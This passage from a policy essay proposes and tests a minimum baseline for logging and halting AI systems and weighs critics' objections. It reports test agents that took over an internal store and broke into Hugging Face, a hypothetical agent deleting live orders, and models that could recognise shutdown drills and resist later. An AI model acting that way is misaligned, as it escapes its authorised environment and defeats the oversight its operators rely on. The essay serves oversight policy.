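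Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the standard would also cover "tamper-proof" logs. A hash chain would reveal tampering but not prevent it. The standard would be voluntary for most organisations, though the bill would press federal contractors to meet it. Neither summary of the bill mentions retention periods, a time limit for revoking access or conditions for restarting an agent. NIST would have a year to write the standard, so it might not appear until 2028 even if Congress passed the bill before its term ends on 3 January 2027.

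### The draft

A usable baseline has to supply the numbers that these lists leave out. The draft below uses numbers from existing rules where suitable ones exist. The numbers marked "inference" come from no law or standard, and an operator with better data should replace them.

| Requirement | Origin of the numbers |
|---|---|
| 1. Log every step in which the system reads from or acts on something outside the model, or decides about a person. Include the time, versions, authority, input, result and any approval. | No numbers |
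| 2. Keep the log where the system cannot change it, and give an outsider its latest fingerprint every day. | One day: inference |
| 3. Keep complete entries for six months, and the metadata of outside actions for two years. | Six months: EU AI Act, Articles 19 and 26(6). Two years: inference |
| 4. After a complaint or a serious alert, stop deleting the relevant entries for 60 days, or longer if an investigator asks. | 60 days: US flight recorder rules |
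| 5. For every hour the system runs, name a person who may halt it without asking anyone. | No numbers |
| 6. Test the stop before launch and once a year, in a drill outside office hours that starts with a harmful action. | One year: the review of controls under SEC Rule 15c3-5 |
| 7. Halt the system within 5 minutes, 1 hour or 24 hours of the harmful event, depending on severity. | All three: inference |
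| 8. Restart only after someone has saved the logs, removed the cause or the permission that made the harm possible, repaired half-finished work and approved the restart by name. | No numbers |

The five-minute limit applies when the harm is hard to reverse or the system has left its authorised environment. An operator has one hour if the harm is reversible but growing, and 24 hours in other cases, such as poor decisions. All three are upper limits, and a fast system may need a shorter one. Most manual halts take longer than five minutes, so in practice the limit requires an automatic pause.

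### A tool that screens CVs

Suppose an employer rents a tool that screens 300 applications a day. After an update in March, the tool rejects 70% of applicants over fifty and 60% of younger ones. The log shows which version assessed each person, so once somebody suspects the update, the employer can find everyone it affected and have people reread their applications. The manager named under requirement 5 can stop using the tool without waiting for the vendor.

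At one megabyte per application, six months of log entries take up less than 40 gigabytes. Stopping the tool takes more resources, because staff would have to read 300 applications a day by hand, which is 25 hours of work at five minutes each. An employer without three spare people will be reluctant to stop the tool. Koch and Wellbrock consider employment decisions an unsuitable starting point for agents in smaller companies. Such a company would be safer with a tool that sorts applications but cannot reject anyone.

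The employer cannot meet the 24-hour limit here. If 50 of the day's applicants are over fifty, chance alone typically shifts the gap between the two groups by about 7 percentage points, so a 10-point gap on a single day is weak evidence of bias. Over ten working days, chance shifts the gap by only about 2 points and the bias becomes clear, but by then the tool has screened 3,000 people. The employer also has to know who belongs to which group, and it can estimate age from most CVs but often not ethnicity or disability, so it could miss bias based on either.

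Six months is also too short, because a rejected applicant may have years to complain. Keeping complete entries for four years, as California requires, would solve this, but the employer would then hold about 300,000 applications.

### A coding agent with access to live systems

The draft works better for a coding agent. Suppose the retailer lets an agent repair its website, and the agent mistakes the live order database for a test copy and begins deleting orders one by one. The unusual number of deletions triggers an automatic pause. The database's own entries show which orders are missing, and the developer on call restores them from a backup.

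This depends on the agent having its own account. If it works through a developer's account, the log attributes the deletions to the developer. Koch and Wellbrock cite a Cloud Security Alliance survey in which 68% of organisations could not clearly distinguish agents' actions from people's. Many companies would therefore have to reorganise their accounts before requirement 1 helped much.

Storage is again cheap. Fifty agents that each make 10,000 tool calls a day, at 5 kilobytes an entry, produce about 450 gigabytes of logs in six months, which fits on one ordinary disk. Keeping someone available to shut the agents down at any hour is harder, because the 168 hours in a week amount to more than four full-time jobs. A small firm could pay employees to be on call, or let the agents access live systems only during office hours.

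Operators can't halt an agent in time if it deletes the whole database with one command, which takes less than a second. IMDA's advice to require approval before irreversible actions addresses this, as does software that keeps deleted data recoverable for a while. Bengio and colleagues report that Google Cloud has called for "agent undo stacks", which bundle an agent's actions so that operators can reverse them together. Undo stacks would not recall emails the agent has already sent.

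The draft also overlooks programs that the agent leaves behind. Suppose the agent writes a weekly clean-up program that mistakenly deletes unpaid orders along with abandoned ones. By the time the program runs, the agent has finished, so there is no agent to halt, and the database records the deletions under the program's name. To trace and stop the deletions, the retailer needs the program to carry an identifier for the agent session that created it. A halt should then cover everything with that identifier.

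### An open-weight model on a private laptop

Someone downloads an open-weight model to their laptop and connects it to software that reads their email, books travel and pays bills. A local log, such as the one Zhang built, would help them find out why the resulting agent booked the wrong flight. Disconnecting the laptop from the internet would stop further bookings within seconds. But after six months the log would contain a detailed record of the owner's private life, stored on a laptop that could be stolen.

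Most of the other requirements make little sense for a private person. The owner cannot name anyone to watch the agent while they sleep, has no auditor to receive fingerprints and can delete the log at any time. To check compliance, an authority would have to search private computers, and most mistakes by a personal agent are not serious enough to justify that intrusion. Lawmakers have mostly avoided this, and both the EU AI Act and the AI Kill Switch Act before the US House of Representatives contain exemptions for personal use.

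An exemption also covers dangerous uses. Bengio and colleagues estimate that open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones and note that users can remove their safeguards fairly easily. A person who uses such a model to commit fraud will not keep logs that could help the police.

Publishers of agent software can do more than the owner. They can supply a log and a stop button that are on by default, and have the agent run under a separate account with few permissions. Huawei Cloud has warned that OpenClaw runs directly on the computer with the user's permissions, so an attacker who takes over the agent controls the machine.

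Banks, shops and email services keep records that the laptop's owner cannot delete. OpenAI signs its ChatGPT agent's web requests so that websites can verify they came from the agent. Nobody can make a private agent sign its requests, but a bank could set a low limit on unsigned automated payments.

### A frontier model inside its developer

The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face is a good test of the baseline for models that a developer uses only internally. Requirement 8 might have prevented it. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests two days after it found that agents had taken over an internal software store, and the break-in followed four days later. If OpenAI had been required to remove the access that let the agents take over the store before it resumed the tests, the pause would probably have been longer. Staff would also have had more time to connect the takeover with the message board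 that another team had seen in May.

Requirement 5, by contrast, would probably have changed nothing, because the people on call on 27 June saw no reason to stop the test. OpenAI's later rule, that staff should pause unless they can show that an alert is false, is a better safeguard.

Frequent pauses are expensive at this scale. If a test runs on 10,000 chips at €2 an hour each, an hour's pause costs €20,000, and ten false alarms a week cost about €10 million a year. A leading laboratory can afford that, but its researchers will have a reason to ask for less sensitive alerts. Researchers should therefore not set the alert threshold for their own tests.

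A successful drill also proves less when the model can recognize the drill. Bengio and colleagues list this ability, known as evaluation awareness, among the tendencies that undermine safety testing. A model might stop when told to in the drill and resist later, so the drill should cut off the model's access rather than rely on its cooperation. Bengio and colleagues also warn that developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, which can make the oversight itself hard for staff to verify. Someone who sees only another model's summary of an alert has little basis for dismissing the alert.

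Finally, the draft does not specify when its duties begin. If they began when a company put a system on the market, as many of the European duties do, this model might never have been subject to them.

### The revised baseline

Requirements 2 and 4 can stay as they are. The others need changes, and the coding agent shows that a ninth is necessary.

| Requirement | Revision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
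| Scope | The duties begin when the system first runs, including inside its developer. Private users are exempt, but publishers of agent software must supply a log and a stop button, switched on by default. | Laptop, frontier model |
| 1. Logging | Programs and scheduled jobs carry an identifier for the agent session that created them. | Coding agent |
| 3. Retention | If people can challenge a decision, the operator keeps the complete entries until the deadline for a challenge has passed. | CV tool |
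| 5. Stop authority | A severe alert automatically pauses the system and starts any fallback that other services need. The system stays paused until the named person shows that the alert is false. | Frontier model |
| 6. Drill | The drill cuts off the system's access, and that of everything the system started, without relying on its cooperation. | Coding agent, frontier model |
| 7. Response time | For harm that shows only in statistics, the operator decides in advance how many cases the system may handle between checks, and halts it within 24 hours of a failed check. | CV tool |
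| 8. Restart | If the system left its authorised environment, someone outside the company must also approve the restart. | Frontier model |
| 9. Irreversible actions (new) | A person approves an action that nobody can undo, or the system delays it long enough for someone to cancel it. | Coding agent |

The CV tool could be checked every 3,000 applications, or about every ten working days. This number is also an inference, and it depends on how large a bias the employer wants to detect. Finding a 5-point gap with the same confidence would take about four times as many applications.

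Two of the failures remain. The employer still cannot detect bias against people it has no way to identify, and none of the nine requirements would stop a criminal with a downloaded model. The time limits are also untested. If operators had to publish the results of their yearly drills, regulators could check whether five minutes is realistic and adjust the limit.

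## Should one minimum apply to every AI system?

The draft baseline puts the same core duties on a CV tool, a coding agent and a frontier model. The argument for such a universal minimum has four premises:

1. The people an AI system harms are often not the people who run it.
2. Companies therefore spend less on logs and stops than the possible harm justifies.
3. Existing rules overlap enough for governments to align them.
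4. A minimum leaves room for stricter rules.

Critics dispute each of these, and some also object to compulsory logs and stops in themselves.

### Who is harmed and who pays

Representative Ted Lieu bases his case for compulsory stops largely on harm to outsiders. *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) points out that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, as well as a customer of another AI company, and used exposed logins to get into at least four public services. None of these organisations had agreed to take part in OpenAI's test. *Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) describes a 2018 accident in Arizona in which a self-driving car killed a woman crossing the street. The car detected her 5.6 seconds before hitting her but could not classify her, and the person meant to take over was allegedly watching television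 on a phone.

System failures often harm outsiders, but not always. Knight Capital's router mostly hurt the firm itself, and the duplicate-merging agent hurts the retailer first. Companies already have a reason to prevent such losses.

The reason is weaker when other people bear the loss. Suppose a tested stop would cost the retailer €5,000 a year and would prevent €20,000 of harm in an average year, of which €2,000 falls on the retailer and €18,000 on its customers. The stop is clearly worth having, but the retailer loses €3,000 by paying for it unless it expects to compensate the customers:

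the company pays for the stop if €2,000 + (chance of having to compensate × €18,000) > €5,000

The chance has to exceed one in six. According to NDTV's *Can We Shut Down AI?*, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta considers market incentives and legal liability the best safeguards, which implies that the chance is usually high enough. Dickinson (2026) defends this view more fully in *Law Proofing the Future*, arguing that courts can apply the old law of negligence, contract and fraud to new technology case by case, whereas legislators have to guess how the technology will develop.

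Liability is hard to rely on here because it depends on evidence. Hugging Face could not have sued anyone while it did not know whose agents had attacked it. A good log also makes it easier for customers to prove a case against the company that keeps it, so a company that thinks only of its own costs has a reason to keep a poor one. Liability works much better when a separate rule requires companies to keep logs.

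Most respondents to the Kiteworks survey had no tested way to stop an active agent. This is consistent with the claim that companies spend too little, but doesn't prove it, because some of those companies may run agents that can do little damage. Companies can already buy tools to stop agents. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a Salesforce product that can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a company's whole account.

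### Overlap between the rules, and unfinished standards

Governments agree that AI systems should keep logs, but not on what the logs should contain. They have written few rules on who may stop a system or how quickly, so a common rule on halting would be easier in one respect because it would replace few national ones. A common retention period would be harder to set because national rules can conflict with it. For example, Germany's Road Traffic Act requires some automated-driving data to be deleted after six months, which would contradict a two-year minimum for the same data.

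In *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, Bisconti and Galisai (2026) are more hopeful about aligning European and global standards, and they recommend importing global clauses wherever possible. Global standards on AI management and risk already contain many of the duties in European law, and the Vienna Agreement lets European and international bodies develop standards in parallel.

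Bisconti and Galisai explain why AI standards are not ready. A standard needs tests that independent laboratories can repeat with similar results, but the same model can answer the same question differently. Models also change after release, providers often do not control all their data, and small changes in test data can cause large drops in performance.

These are good reasons to postpone a rule on how accurate or fair a system must be, but weaker reasons to postpone rules on logging and shutdown. An inspector can check whether revoking a password stopped an agent, or whether the log contains a payment the bank recorded, without a theory of fairness. Bisconti and Galisai themselves list what a log could contain, including the model version, data sources and tool calls. The baseline's check for biased decisions is the exception because it depends on unsettled methods.

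### Does a minimum become a maximum?

A minimum leaves room for stricter rules only if the law that creates it provides for them. The US federal minimum wage lets states set a higher one. The EU AI Act partly limits stricter national rules. Under its first recital, member states may not restrict the development, marketing or use of AI systems unless the Act expressly authorises them to. The Act makes an exception for national laws that protect workers better, but a country that wanted to require an emergency stop for AI customer-service agents might have no power to do so. In the United States, the House of Representatives voted in 2025 to block enforcement of state AI laws for ten years, and the Senate removed the clause by 99 votes to 1. A federal minimum could revive the attempt to block state laws, so its text should include a clause that preserves stricter rules from the start.

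Companies can also choose to do no more than the minimum. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, warns of "a sort of false baseline of safety", where companies would meet the government's requirements and stop there instead of competing to be safer.

In Zee News' *AI goes rogue?*, Rumman Chowdhury, formerly head of machine-learning ethics at X, wants companies to have effective ways to shut systems down. But she worries that treating the attack on Hugging Face as proof of the need for "a big off switch" lets the industry avoid a structural problem, which is that companies give agents tools and credentials they do not need. For example, a retailer could pass every drill in the draft baseline even if its refund agent had the payroll password.

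The history of cockpit recorders partly supports Thierer. The legal minimum of two hours of sound led to longer recordings, but then kept them at two hours for years after investigators had asked for 25, even though 25-hour recorders add little to the cost of a new aircraft.

From 1979 the US government crashed new cars into a barrier at 35 miles an hour, 5 faster than the legal test at the time, and published the results. A car that barely met the legal standard could get a poor published result, and manufacturers eventually advertised good ratings. Publishing the results of yearly shutdown drills might also encourage AI companies to exceed the minimum, at least where customers can compare suppliers.

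Thierer's objection also assumes that companies would otherwise compete on safety. That is plausible for a few frontier laboratories, some of which accept outside scrutiny that no law requires. It is much less plausible for the ordinary businesses in the Kiteworks survey, because a company without a tested way to shut down its AI systems has no high standard to lower.

### Three kinds of rule

Coglianese and Crum object to fixed rules for a technology as varied as AI. They compare such rules to guardrails, which keep traffic on one road, and argue that AI has more uses than any regulator could map. A ban on using race as an input, for example, does not prevent discrimination if the model can infer race from postcodes, and it may stop developers from checking for bias. They prefer "leashes", rules that require companies to manage their own risks under continuous human supervision.

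*Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) distinguishes three kinds of rules. Prescriptive rules specify the methods a company must use, performance-based rules specify the result it must achieve, and management-based rules require it to assess its own risks, write a plan and follow it.

| What the rule fixes | Example for halting an agent | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The means | Every agent must have its own password | The company follows the rule, but the agent has another way in |
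| The result | In a drill, the agent must stop within five minutes | The limit is too slow for one system and needlessly fast for another |
| The plan | The operator calculates its own time limit and tests it | The company writes a plan and nobody follows it |

In *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), Coglianese and Lazer studied rules on food safety, industrial safety and pollution. They found that requiring companies to write their own plans suits industries in which companies differ widely and a regulator has difficulty measuring results. AI companies differ widely, but a regulator can easily measure some results, such as how long a system takes to stop in a drill, and can directly inspect some means, such as where the operator keeps the log. The fairness of a hiring system is much harder to measure, so requiring a plan is the better approach for that.

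The draft baseline already combines three approaches. It prescribes means when it requires a named person and a log that the agent cannot change, sets a result when it limits the response to five minutes, and relies on a plan when it lets the operator of a CV tool decide how many applications to process between checks. The objection that risks differ is therefore strong against the uniform time limits but weak against the named person. Coglianese and Crum's leash analogy supports this division, because they stress that a leash protects nobody unless a human keeps hold of the handle, and an operator with neither a log nor a way to stop the system lacks that control.

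There is some evidence that planning rules change behaviour. Fourteen American states adopted them for toxic chemicals in the 1990s, and in data on about 31,000 plants, those under the rules cut their releases more than the others did. However, the plants reported their own releases, and chemical releases are far easier to count than unfair decisions. A firm's own reviews can also miss serious risks, as Knight Capital's did when they overlooked the router. Nobody has yet measured whether a minimum for AI logs or shutdown improves practice or stops it from improving.

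*From Principles to Rules* (2024), a book chapter on frontier AI, recommends that regulators start with broad principles, supervise developers closely and make the rules more specific as they learn. This is sensible for a handful of laboratories that a regulator can visit. It would work badly for small operators such as retailers, because nobody will closely supervise millions of them, and most would rather have a short instruction than a duty to analyse their own risks.

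### Small companies and open-source developers

A fixed cost takes a larger share of a small company's revenue. If meeting the minimum cost every operator €10,000 a year, that would be 2.5% of revenue for a company that earns €400,000 and 0.0025% for one that earns €400 million. Dickinson adds that the largest technology companies tend to shape the rules meant to restrain them, and that agencies are slow to correct outdated rules. A minimum based on the logging tools of three large vendors could exclude other vendors.

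But small companies also have the weakest controls. Darren Guccione, who runs the security company Keeper Security, told ITPro that they are more likely to depend on the same few frontier models. ITPro adds that they are less likely to invest in their own safety mechanisms. Exempting them would remove the duty from the companies where it would make the most difference. Rejection by an employer with twenty staff also harms an applicant as much as rejection by a larger one.

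Shifting work from small operators to vendors makes more sense than exempting small operators from the requirements. A vendor can build the log and the shutdown control once for all its customers. A small customer then has to test the control once a year and name someone who may use it. Small operators could also skip the daily fingerprint for systems whose mistakes are easy to reverse. The main remaining burden is having someone available outside working hours.

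Thierer compares AI regulation with American drone rules, which required years of approvals and held back an industry that China came to dominate. The comparison fits licensing better than it fits this baseline, which doesn't require permission before launch. Gary Barlet of Illumio argues in ITPro that clear requirements encourage companies to adopt AI, because uncertainty deters them more than rules do. Barlet and Guccione both work for companies that sell security products, so they have an interest in such requirements.

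The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li argued in Fortune in 2024 that the shutdown duty in California's SB 1047 would devastate open-source work, because programmers would hesitate to build on a model that somebody might later delete. A rule that applies to whoever runs a copy of a model, rather than to whoever published its weights, addresses most of this concern. It does not fully protect volunteers who publish agent software, because under the baseline they must supply a log and a stop button. A company can do this easily, but an unpaid programmer may decide not to publish at all. Applying the duty only to commercially distributed software would avoid this problem, but it would also exempt some popular free agents.

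### When logs become surveillance

In April 2014 the Court of Justice of the European Union struck down a directive that required telephone and internet companies to keep records of everyone's communications for between six months and two years. The records showed who contacted whom, when and from where, but not what was said. The Court found that such data could reveal a great deal about people's private lives and might make them feel under constant surveillance. It also objected that the directive covered practically everyone, including people with no connection to a crime.

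Under the draft baseline, operators would be asked to keep the metadata of an agent's outside actions for two years, the longest period in the annulled directive. The purpose differs from the directive's, since these records are meant to show what a company's system did. But the logs of an assistant that reads someone's email and books their travel are also a record of that person's life. Employers could use the logs to check how quickly staff approve refunds, and police could request them in cases unrelated to the AI system.

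Starting each investigation with the entries for one case would reduce the danger, and so would two legal limits. The logging duty should exclude conversations with a system that takes no outside action and decides nothing about anyone. The law should also allow compulsory logs to be used only for investigating the system and settling disputes about its decisions. Some intrusion would remain, since an operator must keep records about many people to have evidence for the few who will need it.

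### A stop as a target

A switch that can halt an AI system is also useful to someone who wants to cause an outage. The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch* (2026) reports concerns that a built-in switch could make systems more vulnerable to hackers. Lawyers and technologists writing in the Washington Examiner (*An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it*, 2026) expect a compulsory switch to create new dangers for critical infrastructure, and prefer rigorous testing, secure design and resilience. According to Reason, fear of a single point of failure also helped to defeat a 2010 proposal for an American "internet kill switch". Thierer worries as much about a government abusing a switch over a communications system as about hackers.

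The harm an attacker can do with a shutdown switch depends on how many systems it reaches. If 200 employers rent a hiring system and each has its own way to disconnect it, an attacker who steals one password stops one employer's screening, whereas stealing the password to a vendor's switch for all of them stops screening at all 200. Helen Toner of Georgetown University, a former member of OpenAI's board, says in NDTV's *Former OpenAI Board Member Warns No 'Kill Switch' Will Help* that no single switch can solve every problem, but emergency overrides at different layers can deal with some of them.

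The baseline mainly requires shutdown switches that each affect only a few users. For the few switches that affect everyone, a company can require two people to act together. It can also design these switches so that they can only stop the system, which prevents a thief from using them to read data or give the agent new instructions.

The objection is much stronger against plans for central control. Axios describes a 2024 proposal by the Center for New American Security, a Washington think tank, for chips that run only with a valid authorisation. *An AI 'Kill Switch'*, by the campaign group ControlAI, calls for governments to be able to stop several companies at once, and suggests there could even be an international switch. ControlAI is right that finding the responsible person at another company could take hours or days. A staffed emergency line at every provider would remove much of that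 delay without creating a switch that could disable a whole industry.

Even a justified halt can do damage. Nicolas Papernot, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, told AFP in the NDTV report that cutting off computing power will become harder as institutions depend more on AI, because legitimate services would stop too. He said the costs would be "enormous". The risk of such damage strengthens the case for narrow halts and fallbacks, but it is a poor reason to have no emergency shutdown, since a hospital that cannot work for an hour without its model is just as vulnerable to a power cut or a faulty update. Jean-Gabriel Ganascia of Sorbonne University considers growing dependence on AI a more concrete risk than an AI with a will of its own.

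### Alternatives to a universal minimum

| Alternative | Main advantage | Main weakness for logs and stops |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds by use or size | Spares most systems any cost | Misses cheap agents with powerful permissions |
| Sector rules | Fit the risks of each field | Leave gaps between fields |
| Liability and insurance | Let companies choose their own precautions | Depend on evidence that may not exist |
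| Mutual recognition | Lets each country keep its own rules | Works only if the rules are about equally strict |

The easiest thresholds to apply are numerical, such as California's 10^26 operations or the $500 million revenue test in the AI Kill Switch Act. But the duplicate-merging agent falls below every such threshold and outside the EU's list of high-risk uses, and it can still delete 49,000 records in a night. An agent's permissions are a better guide to the harm it can cause than the size of its model. A threshold based on permissions would cover an agent that can pay, delete or send, and exclude one that can only make suggestions.

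Bisconti and Galisai defend sector rules as one layer of a larger system. They point out that a logging policy adequate for a retail chatbot would not satisfy a forensic audit of a police system. They therefore propose that a general standard define the methods and a sector profile set the thresholds. They also warn that a sector authority and a digital technology authority may each assume that the other is checking a particular control. A universal minimum gives both authorities a definite requirement to check.

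*The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance* (Shamir and Khullar, 2025) notes that the European Union withdrew a proposed AI Liability Directive that year. That directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. The revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, still gives companies a reason to keep logs, because it covers software and lets a court presume that a product was defective if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence. But it compensates people only for injury, damaged property and lost data, so it would not help an applicant whom a hiring system had unfairly rejected.

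Insurers could add to the pressure on companies by charging less to those that pass a shutdown drill. To set prices, they need to know how often AI agents cause losses and how often emergency shutdowns work, but that information is missing now. Compulsory logs and published drill results would help this insurance market develop.

Mutual recognition means one country accepts a product because it meets another's rules. Many countries already do this for vehicle parts under a UN agreement. It would work badly for AI logs today. If the EU accepted a hiring system because it complied with South Korean law, which doesn't require logging, applicants in Europe could be left without logs. Countries need similar minimum requirements before they can safely recognise each other's checks.

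The best case is for a minimum that covers every AI system that acts on something outside the model or makes decisions about people. Each of these systems should have a log and someone who can stop it. The required shutdown speed and log retention period should depend on the harm the system could cause. For a spam filter, the mail program's own log and off switch would probably be enough.

### Who could set it: the Manchester Compact

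The most prominent opportunity for a common minimum is the Manchester Compact, which the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed on 30 November 2026. Britain will lead the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, in 2027, and IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* gives 27 and 28 November 2027 as the dates of the Manchester summit. As 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out, the compact would rest on four principles:

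- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The idea of people noticing a problem and stepping in explains why systems need both logs and stops, but the published outline contains no log fields, retention periods or time limits. The UK AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. If those standards specified who may halt a system and how operators must test the halt, the compact would add requirements that no existing framework has.

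A single minimum for every AI system looks unlikely to become binding. *The G20's Quiet Rebuttal to the AI Arms Race* (Turobov, 2025) found consistently cooperative language on AI in 71 official G20 documents, but the principles the group adopted in 2019 are not binding. At the 2025 G20 summit, India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, proposed a global AI compact with effective human oversight and "auditable" systems (Mohan, 2025, *India's message clear, trade should be trusted*). The United States boycotted that summit. President Donald Trump has since written that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president (Associated Press, 2026, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*).

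American opposition matters most for frontier models, because American companies develop most of the strongest ones. It matters less for the retailer or the employer, because each government can regulate the companies that use AI on its own territory. Other governments also have a new reason to want agreed conditions for a halt. Manthorpe, in *Andy Burnham's AI Question*, describes "a major panic" among AI thinkers outside the United States after Washington cut off access to Fable 5. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's argument that the United States has no coherent legal framework for using this power. A compact could at least commit governments to give reasons, and notice where possible, before a halt that affects users abroad.

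Congress might act first, but it is also divided. In September, Senator Rand Paul blocked an attempt by a fellow Republican, John Kennedy, to make AI companies build kill switches (The New York Sun's *Rand Paul Spikes Kennedy’s Bill To Mandate AI ‘Kill Switches’*).

Technical bodies can start work on shared methods in the meantime. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations* describes a network, coordinated by Britain, that works on common ways to test advanced AI. Its ten members include the EU, Japan, Kenya and the United States. The network could agree on how to run and time a shutdown drill, which is a smaller task than agreeing on what counts as safe AI. China is not a member, so the network's agreement would not make the method global. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control,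 calls for global action* reports that Burnham accepts the world cannot wait for the 2027 summit.

### Disagreements about facts and about values

Better evidence could settle some of these disputes, but not all of them.

| Question | Fact or value? | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Do companies stop improving once they meet a minimum? | Fact | Drill results from before and after a rule, compared with companies outside it |
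| Does liability make companies keep good logs? | Fact | European court cases under the new product liability rules |
| Do attackers misuse stops more often than stops prevent harm? | Fact | A public record of halts, including false ones |
| Does the baseline cost small companies more than it saves others? | Fact | Surveys of costs and losses |
| Should a small company bear that cost to protect strangers? | Value | Political decision |
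| How much privacy should many people give up so that a few can prove a wrong? | Value | Political decision, within the limits courts set |
| Should one government be able to halt a service that people in another country rely on? | Value | Negotiation between governments |

Dickinson and Lieu also disagree about what to do while the facts are missing. Dickinson would wait, because a bad law is hard to remove and the courts can deal with harm as it occurs, while Lieu would act now, because waiting leaves the risk with people who never agreed to it. More data would reduce their disagreement, but it cannot determine who should bear the risk in the meantime. Legislators could limit the harm from a mistake by letting the time limits and retention periods expire after five years unless renewed. By then the drills and logs would have produced much of the evidence that both sides lack.
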